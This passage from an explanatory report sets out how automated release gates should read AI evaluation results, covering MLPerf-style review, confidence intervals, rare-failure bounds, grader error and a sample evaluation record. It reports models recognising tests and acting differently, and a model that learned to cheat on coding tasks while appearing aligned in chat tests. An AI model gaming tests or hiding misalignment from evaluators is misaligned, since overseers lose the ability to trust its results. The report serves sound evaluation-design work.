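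If the fix is inadequate, the committee can ask the company to withdraw the result or move it to the open division, which allows changes to the model. The closed division requires everyone to use an equivalent model. The committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking. Companies may vote on objections to their own submissions. A random number generator is the last resort for breaking a tie.

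MLCommons members can also object after publication, and an investigator with no conflict of interest then writes a short report. A public change log lists results that MLCommons has modified or invalidated. But the committee's deliberations are confidential, and MLCommons eventually deletes the private repository for each round, so outsiders rarely learn why a result failed review.

Dell, for example, publicly corrected its charts for version 1.1. The revised results include a speech-recognition time of 77.31 minutes, labeled "unverified", and the logs of the ten runs behind it. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results to identify differences in verification status, version and division. AI evaluation records could also label a score "unverified" when nobody has reviewed it.

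### Why speed is easier to measure

MLPerf fixes the model, data and target quality, so the result is a time that anyone with the same machine can measure again. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) describes an audit process in which auditors reset a phone to its factory state, installed the submitting company's app and reran the test. They accepted a result if their numbers were within 5% of the submitted ones.

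An accuracy score is usually used to support a broader claim about questions that aren't on the test. A safety result may be used to claim that a model almost never does something, which takes many trials to establish. The model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. A chip can't do that, although its manufacturer can tune it for the benchmark.

MLPerf's peer review would also be difficult to copy. Hardware companies show each other their code, but frontier AI developers keep their weights and training data secret, and some of their test questions would be dangerous to share. The first stage, in which a program checks the files, would be easier to use in a release gate.

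### How a release gate reads a result

Suppose a company will release the model from the running example only if its accuracy is at least 75%. An automatic gate could work as follows:

1. It checks the log's status, as UK AISI advises, to confirm that the run finished.
2. It compares the hash of the tested model with that of the model awaiting release.
3. It checks that the harness, settings and items match the ones in the rule.
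4. It recalculates the score and interval from the item-level data.
5. It compares the interval with the threshold and gives an outcome and a reason.

The hash matters because companies often update models without changing their names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) raises the concern that even harmless-looking retraining can weaken a model's safety behavior. A pass therefore applies only to the exact version that the evaluator tested.

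People still have to make the decisions behind each check:

| Automatic check | Human judgment |
|---|---|
| Is the interval above 75%? | Is 75% high enough for this use? |
| Did the harness run the specified items? | Do those items measure the right thing? |
| How many runs did the evaluator discard? | Were the reasons good? |
| How many answers did the grader flag? | Are the flagged answers really harmful? |

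Anthropic's biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 informed a decision that relied heavily on human judgment. A program could have calculated the interval for the participants' answers, but there was no cut-off to compare it with. An automatic gate could only have checked that the evidence was complete.

### Pass, fail or insufficient evidence

A gate that compares only the headline score with 75% will often be wrong near the threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 73% would pass about one time in six on 500 independent items, and more than one time in four if the items were clustered as in the earlier example.

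A check that uses the interval has three possible outcomes. The model passes if the whole interval is above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the minimum, the evidence is insufficient to decide.

| Evidence | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 500 correct, independent items | 76.5 to 83.5 | Pass |
| 400 of 500 correct, clustered in 100 passages | 73.9 to 86.1 | Insufficient evidence |
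| 305 of 400 correct, without the items flagged for contamination | 72.1 to 80.4 | Insufficient evidence |
| 340 of 500 correct, independent items | 63.9 to 72.1 | Fail |

The rule has to specify the type of bound, because a developer who could choose it after seeing the score could easily influence close decisions. A company that worries only about releasing a weak model might use a one-sided 95% bound, which lies 1.645 standard errors below the score instead of 1.96. With clusters, this gives a lower bound of 74.9%, so the example model would miss the minimum by a tenth of a point.

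Requiring the interval's lower bound to be above 75% can also fail a model whose true accuracy is above 75%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would pass this gate about 78% of the time if the items were independent, but only about 38% of the time when they are clustered by passage. If the score stayed at 80%, the evaluator would need 148 passages instead of 100 to get the lower bound above 75%.

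"Insufficient evidence" should block an automatic release just as a fail does. Otherwise a developer could get a weak model through by running a small test. A model that fails needs improvement, while one with insufficient evidence needs a better test or a human decision.

Kaplan cites a real example of this third outcome. In a 2026 Anthropic document, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test. Adding test items would not have solved that problem. A gate with only "pass" and "fail" would have had to record a judgment that the evaluator declined to make.

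Individual answers can be undecided too. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes an AI judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and sends the answer to a person if it is still uncertain. The method limits the error rate among the judge's own verdicts, with a chosen level of confidence, but this guarantee doesn't cover the answers it passes on. If the judge decides 450 of 500 answers, the gate has to wait for people to decide the other 50, which are probably the hardest.

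### Missing fields

A gate should treat a missing required field as insufficient evidence. If the number of clusters is blank, the items may still be dependent, and if the count of discarded runs is missing, some runs may still have been discarded. MLPerf's rules for system descriptions specify which fields need a "meaningful response", which is a stricter standard than Every Eval Ever's, where "unknown" is a valid harness name.

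Some fields won't apply to every test. For example, a reasoning model may have no temperature setting. The gate could therefore accept "not applicable" with an explanation, but it should still reject "unknown".

Missing values can also pass a gate because of how the rule is written. Inspect gives an unscored item the value NaN, and in most programming languages any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A gate that blocks a model when its failure rate is above 1% would therefore release a model whose rate is NaN, while a gate that releases a model only when the rate is below 1% would block it.

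When item scores are missing, the gate can calculate the lowest and highest possible accuracy. In the earlier run with 380 correct answers on 475 scored items, accuracy on all 500 would be between 76% and 81%. Both are above 75%, but the interval around the lower one starts at 72.3% even if the items are independent, so the gate should request the missing scores.

### Failures that must be rare

Safety gates often set a maximum failure rate instead of a minimum score. Suppose a company will release an agent only if it leaks private data in fewer than 1% of trials. The company runs 100 trials and sees no leaks.

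The usual formula gives an interval of zero width here, so the company needs an exact bound. If the true failure rate is u, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − u)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 trials, u is about 3%, three times the limit. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure.

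Requiring zero failures also rejects many good models. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% would get through 299 trials without a leak only 41% of the time. A company can make the test fairer by allowing a failure or two in a larger number of trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed for a 1% limit | Chance that an agent with a 0.3% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
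| 2 | 628 | 71% |

The company has to choose a row before the test. If it plans 299 trials, sees one leak and then extends the test to 473, the agent gets a second chance to pass, so the risk of approving a bad agent is higher than 5%.

These figures also assume that the trials are independent. Sixty scenarios with five rewordings each give 300 trials, but if the agent responds to all five versions in the same way, the company has only 60 independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 4.9%.

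### When the grader makes mistakes

Reading hundreds or thousands of transcripts is slow, so evaluators often use a language model to flag failures. The model's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it does not flag. The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

The share of answers that the grader flags is

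flagged rate = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true failure rate

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of a model's answers. Rearranging the formula gives

true failure rate = (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.013

So the true failure rate is about 1.3%, less than half the flagged rate. In 10,000 answers, the grader would correctly flag about 103 failures, miss 26 and wrongly flag 197 acceptable answers.

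This estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 97.5%, the true failure rate would be about 0.6%, which is below the company's 1% limit. If it were 98.5%, the rate would be about 1.9%. A gate therefore needs to account for uncertainty about the grader as well as the model.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a way to do this. People label a small set of answers, which the evaluator uses to estimate the grader's error rates. The grader then labels a much larger set. If L is the limit on true failures, the corresponding limit on flagged answers is

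L′ = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × L

For L = 1%, this is 2.78%. The gate has to use a lower cut-off than that to allow for chance:

cut-off = L′ − 1.645 × √( L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × S(1 − S)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ )

S is the grader's sensitivity and F is its false positive rate. The grader labels n answers, while people label m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable answers. The first term under the root comes from chance variation in the n answers, and the other two come from estimating the grader's error rates.

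With 10,000 machine-labeled answers, 100 human-labeled failures and 400 human-labeled acceptable answers, the cut-off is about 1.6%. The automatic labeler would mistakenly flag about 2% of the answers from a model that never failed, so that model would not pass. Having people label 5,000 acceptable answers instead of 400 would raise the cut-off to about 2.4% and give a perfect model a good chance of passing. For a limit this low, it would be less work to have people check 299 trials directly.

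AI graders help more when failures are common. Feng and colleagues ran their simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels. By their criterion, the grader in this example would improve on human labels alone with a limit of 25% and a true failure rate of 20%, but not with a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.3%. They warn that their approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare.

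Another approach is to have people review only the flagged answers, which in the example would be 300 instead of 10,000. This review would remove the false alarms but not find the 26 missed failures, so the evaluator would still need an estimate of the sensitivity.

Some gates check whether a new version is worse than the old one. Kaplan argues that a grader's errors largely cancel in this comparison if it makes the same errors on both versions, unless behavior changes in a way the grader can't detect. Kaplan first compares two samples from one unchanged model, where any difference must be noise. If a later comparison finds no change, the evaluator should report how large a change the test could have missed.

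### Repeated attempts

An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If the company can run 299 new trials each time the agent doesn't pass, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The company could keep the overall risk at 5% by dividing it among the attempts. With ten planned attempts, each would have a risk of 0.5% and need 528 trials without a failure. This works only if the record counts every attempt, including those the evaluator abandoned. Changing the grader between attempts creates the same problem, so Feng and colleagues advise choosing the grader on separate data.

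Other benchmarks do not score a system by its best run. The 2026 rules from SPEC, which publishes tests of computer processors, let a tester run each benchmark three times and use the median, or run it twice and use the slower time. A safety gate could require an agent to pass two separate sets of 299 trials. That would cut the chance of approving an agent with a failure rate at the 1% limit to about 0.25%, but an agent with a 0.3% failure rate would pass both sets only about 17% of the time.

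Companies should be able to retest a model after fixing a real problem. The new test needs fresh items, because a developer who has studied the old failures may have fixed only those cases.

### Training toward the gate

A developer can also raise the chance of a pass by training the model on material that resembles the test. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. It would therefore have passed a release gate that used only chat tests.

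Kaplan's own experiments show a related problem, that safety results can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, the model's behavior looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan recommends testing safety in both settings. The experiment used one small reasoning model, so the size of the effect may differ in frontier models, but running a gate both ways is an easy precaution.

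A company can make it harder to train a model toward the gate by withholding the final test items from the training team, replacing them regularly, and adding a test in a different format. If scores rise on the gate's usual items but not on the new ones, the improvement is probably narrow.

### A complete record

The record below uses invented specifics to show the information a gate needs to judge the 80% model. All its fields exist in Every Eval Ever except those inside the `details` object, which are additions.

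```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "example-500/example/model-2026-10/1793000000",
  "evaluation_timestamp": "1792454400",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1793000000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Lab",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "example-harness", "version": "2.1"},
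  "model_info": {
    "name": "Example Model",
    "id": "example/model-2026-10",
    "developer": "Example Lab",
    "inference_platform": "Example Lab API"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "Example-500",
    "source_data": {
      "dataset_name": "Example-500",
      "source_type": "hf_dataset",
      "hf_repo": "example-org/example-500",
      "hf_split": "test",
      "samples_number": 500
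    },
    "metric_config": {
      "evaluation_description": "Share of questions answered correctly",
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.80,
      "uncertainty": {
        "standard_error": {
          "value": 0.031,
          "method": "analytic, clustered by passage"
        },
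        "confidence_interval": {
          "lower": 0.739,
          "upper": 0.861,
          "confidence_level": 0.95,
          "method": "normal, two-sided"
        },
        "standard_deviation": 0.40,
        "num_samples": 500
      },
      "details": {
        "quantity": "generalized_accuracy",
        "n_clusters": 100,
        "cluster_unit": "passage",
        "answers_per_item": 1,
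        "items": {"planned": 500, "completed": 500, "scored": 500},
        "model_sha256": "<hash of the tested weights>",
        "dataset_revision": "7c1e0b4",
        "reasoning_effort": "high",
        "safeguards": "on",
        "grader": "exact match with answer key",
        "contamination": {
          "method": "13-word overlap with training data",
          "n_flagged": 100,
          "score_flagged": 0.95,
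          "score_clean": 0.7625,
          "web_access": "none"
        },
        "runs": {"started": 1, "crashed": 0, "discarded": 0},
        "gate": {
          "minimum": 0.75,
          "pass_if": "lower end of interval is at or above minimum",
          "fail_if": "upper end of interval is below minimum",
          "otherwise": "insufficient_evidence",
          "rule_fixed_on": "2026-08-01",
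          "attempt": 1,
          "attempts_planned": 1,
          "outcome": "insufficient_evidence",
          "reason": "interval includes minimum"
        }
      }
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {
        "temperature": 1.0,
        "max_tokens": 4096,
        "reasoning": true,
        "prompt_template": "<full text of the prompt>"
      }
    }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
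    "format": "jsonl",
    "file_path": "example-500-items.jsonl",
    "hash_algorithm": "sha256",
    "checksum": "<hash of the item-level file>",
    "total_rows": 500
  }
}
```

Every Eval Ever's validator won't detect whether one of the added fields is missing, so the company would need a second schema for `details`. The gate should also recalculate the outcome instead of using the one in the file, because the developer wrote the file.

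Other users can apply their own rules to the same result. For a customer who needs only 70% accuracy, the result would pass because the interval's lower bound is 73.9%.

If a manager releases the model anyway, that decision belongs in a separate signed file containing the `evaluation_id`, the manager's name and the reason. The test result can then stay unchanged as "insufficient_evidence".
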